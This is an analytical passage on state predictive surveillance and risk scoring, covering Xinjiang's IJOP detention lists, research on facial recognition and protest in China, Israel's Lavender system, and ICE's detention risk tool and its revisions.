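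The app was also of little use as one clue among several. About 17 percent of Uyghurs used it, so even if every militant did, militants would have been only about six times as likely to use it as other Uyghurs. That ratio is no better than those of the best courtroom risk scores.

### The reasons given for 2,000 detentions

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture titled "List of IJOP Trainees". It names more than 2,000 people whom the authorities detained between mid-2016 and late 2018, and gives a reason for each detention in a sentence or two. Some were in the camps for using the file-sharing app Zapya. About half of the people listed are women, and Human Rights Watch is confident that all are Uyghurs.

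The evidence that the list is genuine is fairly strong. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and two experts on Xinjiang judged the file authentic. Fourteen of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. A search of China's court database for 20 people listed as having committed crimes found no matches, but that database is far from complete.

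About 10 percent of the people on the list, or just over 200, were listed as detained for "terrorism" or "extremism". The authorities did not accuse any of them of committing, supporting or plotting violence. About four in five were on the list because a relative had shared banned material or had already been detained. About one in five, roughly 40 people or 2 percent of the list, were held for allegedly downloading or sharing such material themselves.

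The other reasons include studying the Quran without permission, travelling to Turkey or to another Chinese city, and repeatedly switching off a phone. Some people were considered suspicious because they were born after 1980, and one man because he had not paid rent on his land. The entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T records that the IJOP flagged her for links to "sensitive countries". It lists four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017, with their length in seconds. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

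The list shows what officials thought was enough to justify a detention to their superiors. It covers only people they detained, so it cannot show how many flagged people they left alone. A second leaked file, the subject of *The Karakax List*, covers people whom the authorities interned because relatives had gone abroad and not returned. It dates from around June 2019 and contains assessments of whether each person should stay in detention. It mentions the IJOP repeatedly, so officials seem to have used the platform when deciding on releases as well as arrests.

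### Did the platform choose the detainees?

Maya Wang, who led Human Rights Watch's research, calls predictive policing in Xinjiang a "pseudo-scientific fig leaf" for vast repression. On this reading, the party had already decided to detain Uyghurs on a large scale and used the platform to justify it. The alternative reading is that the platform selected the victims, many of whom would otherwise have stayed free.

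The quotas are good evidence for Wang's view. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said every locality had a quota. To meet the quotas, officials arrested drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy, and accused them of extremism. Six former officers and administrators also told Kang about quotas, including Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher in Urumqi whom the authorities put in charge of collecting information on her neighbours. ICIJ cites reports that police in some southern villages had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of the adults.

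With a quota that large, accuracy hardly matters. If one adult in 1,000 were a real threat and the platform ranked everyone perfectly, police who detained 40 percent of adults would catch every threat, but only one detainee in 400 would be a threat.

Officials also seem to have searched for some of the reasons on the Aksu list. One man was in a camp because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and had let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. No checkpoint or phone scanner could have recorded that, so the information must have come from old files or from questioning.

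Other cases are hard to explain without the platform. Probably no one in Ms T's neighbourhood knew how long her phone calls were. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, told Kang that the IJOP flagged her in February 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he looked her up and found her name, and she then went to a camp. If her boss had chosen whom to report, she would probably have stayed at work. Kang also describes a young police officer who had forced many people into the camps before the system flagged him too.

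Both readings are partly right, because they concern different decisions. The party seems to have decided roughly how many people to detain, and the platform helped determine which ones. The official's account fits this. When the IJOP was new, the official said, the police and the village committee took away anyone whom officials marked as suspicious. Later, the alerts kept coming but officials rarely marked anyone, so the change must have come from the officials and the policy they were carrying out.

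The platform may also have increased the number of people detained by giving officials reasons to suspect people they would otherwise have overlooked. Researchers would need detention figures from places that began using the platform at different times to test this, but the government has not released any.

### Beijing's defence and the UN's assessment

China's embassy in London responded to the China Cables in 2019 by denying that there were detention camps. It said the sites were vocational training centres for preventing terrorism, where trainees learned Mandarin, law and job skills and could go home regularly. The government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". The embassy said thousands of terrorist incidents had killed thousands of innocent people between the 1990s and 2016, and that there had been none in the three years since.

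The government did face deadly attacks, and preventing more of them was a legitimate aim. Outsiders cannot check its figures because it tightly controls information about violence in Xinjiang. Even if the attacks stopped, the flags may not have been the reason. In the same period, the authorities confiscated passports, set up more than 7,000 police outposts and recruited nearly 100,000 officers. Detaining people on this scale would also prevent some attacks even if officials chose the detainees at random. A million people picked at random from the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims would include about 8 percent of any future attackers.

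The government's own figures contradict the claim of precision. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Even if all of them were among a million detainees, they would make up only about 1.3 percent. Chinese law also defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that many of the 13,000 may have had nothing to do with violence.

Officials could reply that the camps were never meant only for terrorists. In October 2018 Xinjiang's governor, Shohrat Zakir, said their purpose was to reform people suspected of terrorist or extremist leanings. This makes the claim of accuracy impossible to test, because later events can show whether an attack happened but cannot show that a detainee never had extremist leanings.

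The UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022. It concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations there in the name of fighting terrorism and extremism, and that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. It also criticised China's vague legal definitions, which left officials wide discretion over whom to treat as an extremist. Beijing replied that the assessment was based on disinformation and lies from anti-China forces, and that its measures were lawful. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the findings.

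### What the platform has done since

In December 2019 Zakir announced that everyone in the training centres had "graduated". Outsiders could not verify this, and release did not end surveillance. The camps' operations manual, part of the China Cables, required police to keep former detainees in sight for a year.

The IJOP began as a way to find terrorists, but the authorities also used it for other purposes. According to Human Rights Watch, government reports from 2018 and 2019 show officials using its data to vet applicants for police jobs and anti-poverty programmes, and to choose model party members. In Turpan, they used it to pick politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

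The platform may have spread beyond Xinjiang. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has the country's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. The contract was worth 281 million yuan (nearly $43 million). Human Rights Watch could not determine how the police there were using it. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant in Xinjiang who left China in 2024, told Kang that every Chinese city was copying the Xinjiang model, but one person's account is not enough to establish that.

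In 2025 the Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it used surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity" and did not target any ethnic group. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a score that deducted points for being Uyghur. Kang reports that vast numbers of people in Xinjiang and Tibet still faced travel restrictions that year, and that Chinese police systems still ran partly on American hardware and software. There is little public evidence about the IJOP in 2025 or 2026. The leaked bulletins and lists date from 2017 to 2019, so outsiders do not know how many people the platform flags today or how often a flag still leads to detention.

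## Measuring the effect on protest, from 2013

The leaked files from Xinjiang record whom officials detained, but they cannot show whether the detentions prevented anything. Researchers have more data on the rest of China, where local governments publish many of their contracts for surveillance technology and news reports record some of the unrest.

Simply comparing places would still be misleading, because police buy more surveillance technology where people protest. The best-equipped cities might therefore have the most protests even if the technology reduces protest. A fall in protests after a purchase is also weak evidence that the technology works, because unrest often dies down by itself. Researchers need a factor outside police control that makes protest more likely in some places than in others.

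### Facial recognition and the weather

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to measure how facial recognition affected protest. They matched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 to 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software. This gave them 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people. Their data on unrest came from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports, which listed 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands and threats.

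They first confirmed that police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so police were mostly reacting to it.

The next step was to find out whether the software reduced later unrest. Weather affects whether people gather, since a storm can keep them at home and a flood can give them a new grievance. Beraja and colleagues had an algorithm search 18 weather measurements for combinations that predicted unrest, particularly on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then estimated

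unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI) + controls,

where "AI" is the number of facial recognition contracts the police had built up by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the unrest predicted from the weather. If the software does nothing, favourable weather should add as much unrest in a well-equipped prefecture as anywhere else, and β₃ should be zero. If the software works, β₃ should be negative.

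The table shows how much unrest rises, in standard deviations, when the weather is one standard deviation more favourable to it. A large stock is one that is one standard deviation above the average.

| Technology and buyer | Rise with an average stock | Rise with a large stock | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition, police | 0.92 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Facial recognition combined with cameras, police | 0.91 | 0.34 | 62% |
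| Facial recognition, other public bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 | 5% (not significant) |

Cameras without facial recognition made no detectable difference. Software used by the other public bodies, which included hospitals, schools and banks, had no clear effect. This suggests that the result for police does not simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. Accounting for how many officers the police had hired barely changed the result.

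The standard error of the 25 percent estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The police also chose how much software to buy, so well-equipped prefectures may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The unrest data, which come from GDELT, are doubtful too. Andirin and colleagues compared several protest databases and found that GDELT captured none of the protests in a specialist's two-year database on China. Beraja and colleagues reply that their totals are close to counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, although censors probably treat the three differently.

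The equation measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather. In average weather, a larger stock of facial recognition made almost no difference to unrest, and prefectures with large stocks of both software and cameras had somewhat more unrest. Police probably buy most where they expect trouble, which would hide a reduction. The study is good evidence that facial recognition weakens one trigger of unrest, but nobody can calculate from its result how many protests the software prevented.

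The study is also about facial recognition, which identifies people, rather than risk scores, which estimate what they will do. Police may use the software to follow suspects, to identify new faces in a crowd, or to frighten people who know about it, and the contracts do not distinguish between these uses. The results therefore cannot show whether a system like the IJOP, which picks out suspects from a whole population, would reduce protest.

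The purchases also helped the companies. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest released about 49 percent more software over the next two years and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Cameras and neighbourhood workers

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, supports the finding that cameras have little effect without software. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs of China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on the number of protests in a city. In the most heavily watched places, protests were rarer within 200 metres of the cameras, and some may have moved 200 to 400 metres away.

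People still do much of the work of preventing protest in China. Neighbourhoods employ "grid workers", who visit households, settle disputes and report trouble. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, interviewed such workers and found that many start each month with ten points and lose pay as they lose points. They lose one point for skipping visits to people the authorities consider a threat, and two to five for letting a complaint grow into collective action. In Guo's statistical analysis, both cameras and workers were associated with fewer protests, but only a larger number of workers made complaints less likely to escalate. Unlike cameras, workers can promise to fix a problem or threaten the person complaining.

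Governments also monitor their grid workers. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026), from the Population Studies and Training Center, summarises research by Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, on 51,611 procurement contracts. Some cities track grid workers by GPS and make them upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Protests fell in cities that introduced such monitoring. Part of the effect that researchers credit to surveillance of citizens may therefore come from closer supervision of officials.

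### Arrests, welfare and the calendar

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot identify committed opponents has to keep everyone else content with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the opponents, the dictator can jail them and spend less on the rest of the population.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a national police system that links population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Its flags can be very simple. For example, when a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

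About 40 prefectures finished the first phase by 2005, and the other 280 finished later. Counties in the early prefectures then spent between 3.6 and 11.6 percent more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their annual security spending rose by about 29 million yuan per county relative to counties in the other prefectures. Their welfare spending also grew, but by about 31 million yuan less than in the other counties.

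The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Each of these counties then had about 0.1 more known political prisoners a year than other counties, compared with an average of 0.13. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, although it is only about 60 more people a year across all the pilot counties. The cameras are a plausible cause, because the ministry had spread the pilots fairly evenly across the provinces and past arrests did not predict which counties it chose.

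By 2017 the gap had closed. Police may already have jailed most of the active dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide, and Xu could not tell which. He did not measure protest, so the extra arrests show more repression but not necessarily less dissent. His results also suggest that early surveillance systems added to the cost of policing. Beraja and colleagues studied later years and found that police hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

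Police can also prevent protest by detaining dissidents around particular dates. People who cannot safely organise may still gather on a date that everyone remembers, such as the anniversary of a massacre. *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (Truex, 2019) attributes more than 20 percent of detentions of Chinese dissidents from 1998 to 2014 to such dates and events. These detentions tended to be shorter than others and to involve less formal legal procedure. Police seem to have released people once the date had passed. This kind of prediction needs no model, only a list of known dissidents and a list of dates, and if the police detain the wrong person, the mistake may last only a few days.

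### Protests that nobody could foresee

Effective prevention changes which protests happen as well as how many. In Andirin and colleagues' model, a regime blocks any protest whose probability exceeds its cutoff. The opposition knows this, so it does not announce a march that the police would block. It either plans in secret, which takes more effort but is harder to stop, or gives up. The protests that still happen are those that looked unlikely beforehand. After the failed march of 2011, the Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe predicted that protest would come one day and the state would be "caught napping".

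Protests that were easy to foresee therefore put an upper limit on how preventive a regime can be. Suppose outside observers could tell that a march had an 80 percent chance of happening, and it went ahead. If the regime knew at least as much as they did, its cutoff must be 80 percent or higher. Andirin and colleagues define preventiveness as one minus the cutoff, so here it is at most 20 percent.

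They built a monthly index on this idea for 2010 to 2019, using alerts that the security company Crisis24 sends to business travellers. A country scores 0 in a month when an alert gave advance notice of a protest that then took place, and 1 in any other month. Adding data from news, internet searches and social media barely changed the index.

The index fits some well-known cases. In Thailand it rose when the army imposed martial law in 2014, and it often stayed high after martial law formally ended in 2015, while restrictions on protest continued. Across the episodes of martial law and emergency rule that the researchers studied, the average score rose by 0.37 in the six months after repression increased in practice, but only by a statistically insignificant 0.15 after the official start dates. The researchers decided from narrative accounts when repression had really changed, so the stronger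 result depends partly on their judgement.

A high score doesn't prove that a regime is repressive. A country where nobody wants to protest would also score 1, and so would one whose protests Crisis24 missed. In large Iranian cities, its alerts captured only 24 percent of the protests in an expert's database. Andirin and colleagues therefore treat the index as an upper limit on preventiveness.

They also used it to study how other countries respond. In a sample of 119 countries outside the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, new sanctions over human rights or democracy were more likely in the month after a government visibly suppressed a protest. The increase was about half a percentage point, or 79 percent of the baseline of 0.65 percent a month. Prevention did not predict sanctions, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two forms of repression affect sanctions differently.

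If the difference is real, sanctions for suppressing protests could have a perverse effect, because in the model heavier penalties for suppression lead a regime to prevent more protests. The United States imposed sanctions on Cuba after security forces attacked protesters in July 2021, but not after the authorities confined dissidents to their homes that November to prevent another protest.

### The argument that rulers cannot avoid error

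Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that prediction can ever give rulers secure control. They argue that because threats are rare, even an accurate model flags mostly innocent people. They add that people change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. Dissidents leave their phones at home, use coded language or move to private chats, so a model trained on last year's dissidents is bad at identifying this year's. Finally, local officials send their superiors the numbers those superiors want to see, and companies exaggerate what their products can do.

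Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to keep adjusting it, tightening it before sensitive moments and loosening it after a backlash. They call this "threshold whiplash".

The arithmetic is sound, but adaptation helps the regime as well as its opponents. A group that stops using phones and public announcements is harder to find but also has more trouble recruiting. In Andirin and colleagues' model, the drawbacks of secrecy are one reason fewer protests happen. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (Çetinkaya and Lubrani, 2026) describes both effects in Turkey, Serbia and Georgia. Protesters there hide their identities and organise in smaller groups. Protest continues, but whether people take part depends more on how much risk they can bear.

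Zhang's research suggests that governments can also limit shirking by officials. GPS and photographs can prove that a worker visited a house, but not that the worker's report about the household is true. The IJOP's app also logged officials' locations, but at least one official still asked leading questions to close cases quickly.

### Henan, the blank-paper protests and Iran

Anastasopoulos and Lian support their argument with recent cases, some of which fit it better than others. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code on their phones, and a red code could stop them travelling or leaving home. In 2022, people in Henan province were trying to recover their savings from rural banks after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest.

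The officials knew whom they wanted to stop and used a health tool to do it, so this was an abuse of the system rather than a prediction error. Henan is good evidence that officials will misuse any system that can restrict people's movement, and that such misuse can discredit the system. It provides little evidence about false positives, because a perfectly accurate health code would have been just as easy to abuse.

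The blank-paper protests of November 2022 are a better test of whether surveillance prevents dissent. People in several Chinese cities held up empty sheets of paper to protest against the government's "zero-Covid" lockdowns, and some made wider political demands. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, recorded 216 protests against the policy that year. The protests became more frequent over several months and peaked in late November. On 7 December the government, which was also under economic strain, announced the most sweeping easing of its rules since the pandemic began.

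Surveillance did not prevent these protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument holds only if wrong flags helped cause them, which is less certain. Some people were angry about red codes that nobody would explain, but lockdowns confined whole districts, and people would have resented the lockdowns even if every code had been correct. The protests grew for months, which suggests that the authorities had warning. They may have lacked a way to act on it, since detaining a few organisers does little when millions of people share a grievance and need no one to organise them.

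The authorities then pursued participants. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China's 'White Paper' Protests* (2025) reports that more than 100 people are known to have been arrested in November 2022, but the true total is unknown. Chen Pinlin spent more than two years in detention before a court sentenced him to over three years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble".

After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, Iran's government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Many women kept breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The regime survived by shooting protesters and bringing in foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

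Iran used the cameras to enforce a dress code, not to forecast protests, so their failure is weak evidence about prediction. But Iran shows that a government with extensive surveillance can still lose control of the streets and resort to mass killing.

In all of these cases people protested or tried to, and successful prevention rarely makes the news. The cases show that surveillance doesn't make a regime safe from mass protest, but they can't show how often it stops smaller protests, which is closer to what Beraja and colleagues measured. Their estimate is also consistent with large failures, because a 25 percent reduction in the effect of favourable weather leaves three-quarters of that effect in place.

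### When mistakes cost the regime little

Guo's research gives a reason to doubt Anastasopoulos and Lian's assumption that false positives cause enough anger to threaten a ruler. In international surveys from 2017 to 2022, support for government surveillance was higher in China than almost anywhere else. Many of Guo's own respondents did not feel personally at risk, and about 46 percent had no interest in petitions or protests. When Guo showed people a government message about using surveillance to care for children and the elderly, their support rose by nearly one point on a seven-point scale.

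If false positives fall mainly on a minority whom most people never meet, they may do little to reduce the government's support among everyone else. Guo's data came mostly from outside ethnic minority regions such as Xinjiang, so they largely leave out the people who have suffered most from being wrongly flagged. The data may also overstate support, because people who fear the government have reason to give safe answers. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly argue that rulers can mistake a frightened public for a loyal one.

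Police can also avoid much of the problem of rare threats by looking only for people they already know. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at this than at finding unknown dissidents. Moscow police have used facial recognition cameras in the metro to find people who had protested before. Reuters reported in 2023 that, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, police began detaining such people in the metro to keep them from protesting again.

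A metro camera system only has to match a passenger's face to a photograph on file, and an officer can check the match against the passenger's identity papers. The police still have to assume that someone who protested once will do so again. This will often be wrong on any given day, but holding someone for a few hours by mistake has few consequences for the state. The method misses anyone who has never protested before, so it is better at weakening an existing movement than at stopping a new one.

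Nikolay Glukhin went to court over this use of cameras. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police used facial recognition to identify him and arrested him in the metro days later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction in September 2022, but the court could still decide the case because the events happened before then. The judgment set a precedent for countries still under the court's jurisdiction, but it gave Moscow's protesters little practical protection.

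### Fear and self-censorship

Surveillance may also work without being accurate, if people believe that someone might be watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian concede this and call it the "dictator's dividend". They compare it to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which inmates could never tell whether they were being watched. On this view, a system's accuracy matters much less than its reputation, and a government gains by exaggerating what its systems can do. Dragu and Lupu reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion from a model in which technology helps opponents to organise as well as helping the government to stop them. They find that it may still strengthen authoritarian control overall.

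Digital surveillance may also damage social trust less than informers do. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu (2023) gave college students in two regions of China different information about how the state watches people. Digital surveillance was less likely than surveillance by people to undermine the students' trust in one another. Lichter and colleagues had found lasting mistrust in parts of East Germany where the Stasi had more informers. A government that relies on cameras and software might therefore be able to watch more people while doing less of this damage.

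Direct evidence on self-censorship is scarce, partly because people who are afraid to speak may also be afraid to tell a researcher so. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, looked instead at whether people follow everyday rules, using two Chinese surveillance pilots that happened to coincide with national surveys. New surveillance made people more compliant at first, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered the risk of breaking the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect fear to collapse when people see a system fail, but Chen and Zhan's results suggest that fear can also fade without any visible failure.

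## Scores used on Palestinians and on immigrants to the United States, from 2012

Elected governments also score people to act before a feared event, and sometimes those people cannot vote them out. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, nor can noncitizen immigrants vote in US national elections. Israel has mostly used such predictions to look for attackers, and the US immigration agency has used them to decide whom to detain, so not all of this is preemptive repression in the strict sense. The US review of foreign students' speech in 2025 came much closer.

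### Arrests over social media posts

In October 2015 a wave of stabbings, shootings and car-rammings began in Israel and the West Bank. Most of the attackers were young Palestinians acting alone, so there was no organisation for informers to infiltrate. The security services turned to social media. According to reports in Haaretz and The Economist in 2017, they studied what past attackers had posted and used software to search for other Palestinians with similar profiles.

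That April, Haaretz reported that the army and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had identified about 2,200 Palestinians at some stage of planning an attack. Israel had arrested more than 400 of them and given about 400 more names to the Palestinian Authority. Prosecutors charged some people with incitement over their posts. The army held others in administrative detention, which allows it to imprison people without charge, on secret evidence, for renewable periods of up to six months.

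The attacks became rarer during 2016, and Israeli officials gave the monitoring some of the credit. The monitoring may have helped, but the Palestinian Authority was also making arrests, and such waves often fade anyway. Nobody outside the security services can say how many of the 2,200 would have attacked someone. An incitement conviction shows only what a person wrote, so it does not establish that the person would have carried out an attack.

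In October 2017, a Palestinian building worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software mistranslated the caption into Hebrew as "attack them", and police arrested him. They released him a few hours later, after an Arabic speaker read the post.

### Lavender

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel then began a war in Gaza. According to *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), the Israeli army used a machine-learning system of that name to choose people to bomb in the war. Abraham's account, for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Armies may lawfully attack enemy fighters, so the main question is how well Lavender distinguished fighters from civilians.

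The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known members and looked for the same characteristics in everyone else, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses. One source said the training data also included civil defence workers, because the developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely.

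The army used no fixed threshold. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but an officer said the number kept changing with the definition of an operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved general use of the list after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been wrongly marked. If 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million people were members of the two armed wings, Lavender would have had to mark 33,300 of them and 3,700 other people, flagging members at about 500 times the rate of everyone else. The equivalent ratio for courtroom risk scores is between 2 and 6.

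Israel watches Gaza very closely, so its data may have been good enough for this. But the checkers tested whether people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran the territory's government. If they defined affiliation as loosely as the developers did, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The 90 percent figure also applies only to the threshold in use at the time.

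The war may have made the ratings less accurate. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, point out that people in a war zone often change phones and addresses. If moving house raised a person's rating, bombing could have raised the ratings of the civilians it displaced. Nobody has published data that would test this.

A human approved each target. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and called himself a "rubber stamp". That check would catch a woman on the list but not a male civilian. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

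The army denies that Lavender works this way. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own rules.

The 20 seconds, the threshold and the error rate depend on Abraham's anonymous sources, but a senior army officer had publicly described a similar method before the war. In a lecture in February 2023, the officer, from the electronic intelligence unit, Unit 8200, said his team had started from known Hamas members, used software to rank people who resembled them, and set a threshold. He also said people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with a flat denial that the army predicts who is a militant, though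 it doesn't show how officers used such rankings after October 2023. Sania and colleagues note reports that the army has stopped using Lavender, but the army has not confirmed them.

### A score meant to reduce detention

The American case is much better documented, because Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules through years of records requests and a lawsuit (*Manipulating Risk*, 2020). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport, and must decide whether to hold many of them until a judge hears their case. In 2012, under President Obama, ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment, which was supposed to limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to disappear.

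The tool used databases and an interview to produce two scores. The public safety score added points for criminal charges and convictions, from 2 for drug possession to 7 for kidnapping or drink-driving. The flight risk score added points for factors such as having broken bond before, and subtracted them for having family, a stable address or a lawyer. Thresholds turned each score into a low, medium or high risk. The tool then recommended release, detention with the chance to pay a bond, detention without bond, or leaving the choice to a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case.

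Evans and Koulish also asked for the evidence behind the points. ICE sent nothing that showed where the points came from or that they predicted crimes or missed hearings.

Each of the two risks has three levels, so there are nine combinations. The table shows how many of them led to each recommendation for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain.

| Recommendation | 2012–2013 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
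|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Supervisor decides | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Detain, with bond | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Detain, without bond | 0 | 2 | 5 |

ICE also rewrote the score in February 2015 to match the Obama administration's new priorities for deportation, which included people who had arrived recently. Anyone who had entered without permission since the start of 2014 now got 14 points for flight risk, and 9 was enough to count as high. Family, property and other ties could take off 6 points at most, so even someone with all of them would be a medium risk. Having fled from a deportation order in the past no longer counted. Some changes did make the tool more sensible, such as giving no points for most traffic offences.

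Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, counted 19 changes to ICE's risk-scoring tool between 2012 and 2016. They found that officials judged the tool largely by how often ICE officers disagreed with it, and adjusted it to reduce the disagreement. ICE had introduced the tool to restrain officers who detained too many people, but treating officers' decisions as the standard of accuracy made it recommend what they would have done anyway.

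### The end of the release recommendation

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, so it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE also cut referrals by two-thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

ICE confirmed in 2018 that it had removed the option, and said that staff could override the tool. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, ICE also said the tool could still make recommendations about bond. But the rules that Evans and Koulish obtained show no bond recommendation after February 2015.

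*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) measures the change's effect by comparing decisions made just before and just after it. People arrested in early June were probably much like those arrested in late May, so a sudden shift in decisions likely came from the software. Nationally, the share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

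Officers could override the new recommendations. Before the change, they had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release but almost never overrode one to detain, and the latter changed little afterwards. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone. Hausman suggests that ICE officers follow the tool more closely than judges do because they answer to the managers who control it. He could not separate the effect of the missing release recommendation from that of changes ICE made to the flight risk scores at the same time.

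New York's figures fell much further. They come from an analysis Hausman did for detainees who sued ICE. Judge Hellerstein (2020) quotes it in his ruling in *Velesaca v. Decker*.

| Decisions by ICE's New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | under 2% |
| Everyone: offered bond | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low risk on both scores: released | 40% | 3% |
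| Low risk on both scores: offered bond | 7% | 1% |

The software changed nationwide, so that change cannot explain why the figures fell so much further in New York than in the country overall. The detainees argued that the office had secretly adopted a policy of releasing nobody. ICE denied it and said that officers still considered each case. It pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending charges, and that more people were failing to appear at hearings. These points might explain part of the fall in the first two rows, but they are a poor explanation for the fall in the last two, which include only people whom ICE's own tool rated as low risks. Hellerstein found that the detainees would probably be able to prove the policy existed, and ordered ICE to go back to deciding each case individually.

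ICE settled the case in 2022, but the practice continued after the settlement and a change of president. According to Newsday, the office released 0.8 percent of people and offered bond to 0.4 percent between March 2022 and February 2025, mostly under President Biden. In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. The Bronx Defenders, one of the groups that brought the case, say in *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* that he ordered a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

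This is the clearest case of a government adjusting a score to fit a policy. A defender could fairly argue that the administration was entitled to change its detention policy, because setting a threshold is a value judgement and voters had just elected a president who promised more detention. But ICE made the change inside software that it still presented as measuring risk, and the public learned of it a year later from Reuters. If ICE had announced that it would no longer recommend release for anyone, however low the risk, detainees could have challenged the decision at once.

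In July 2025, new ICE guidance treated everyone who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention, wherever officers found them. Until then, such people could usually ask for bond (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The new rule makes their risk scores irrelevant to whether they are detained. Koulish and Evans had already found that 56 percent of the people held under an older mandatory detention rule were not a high risk to public safety by ICE's own measure.

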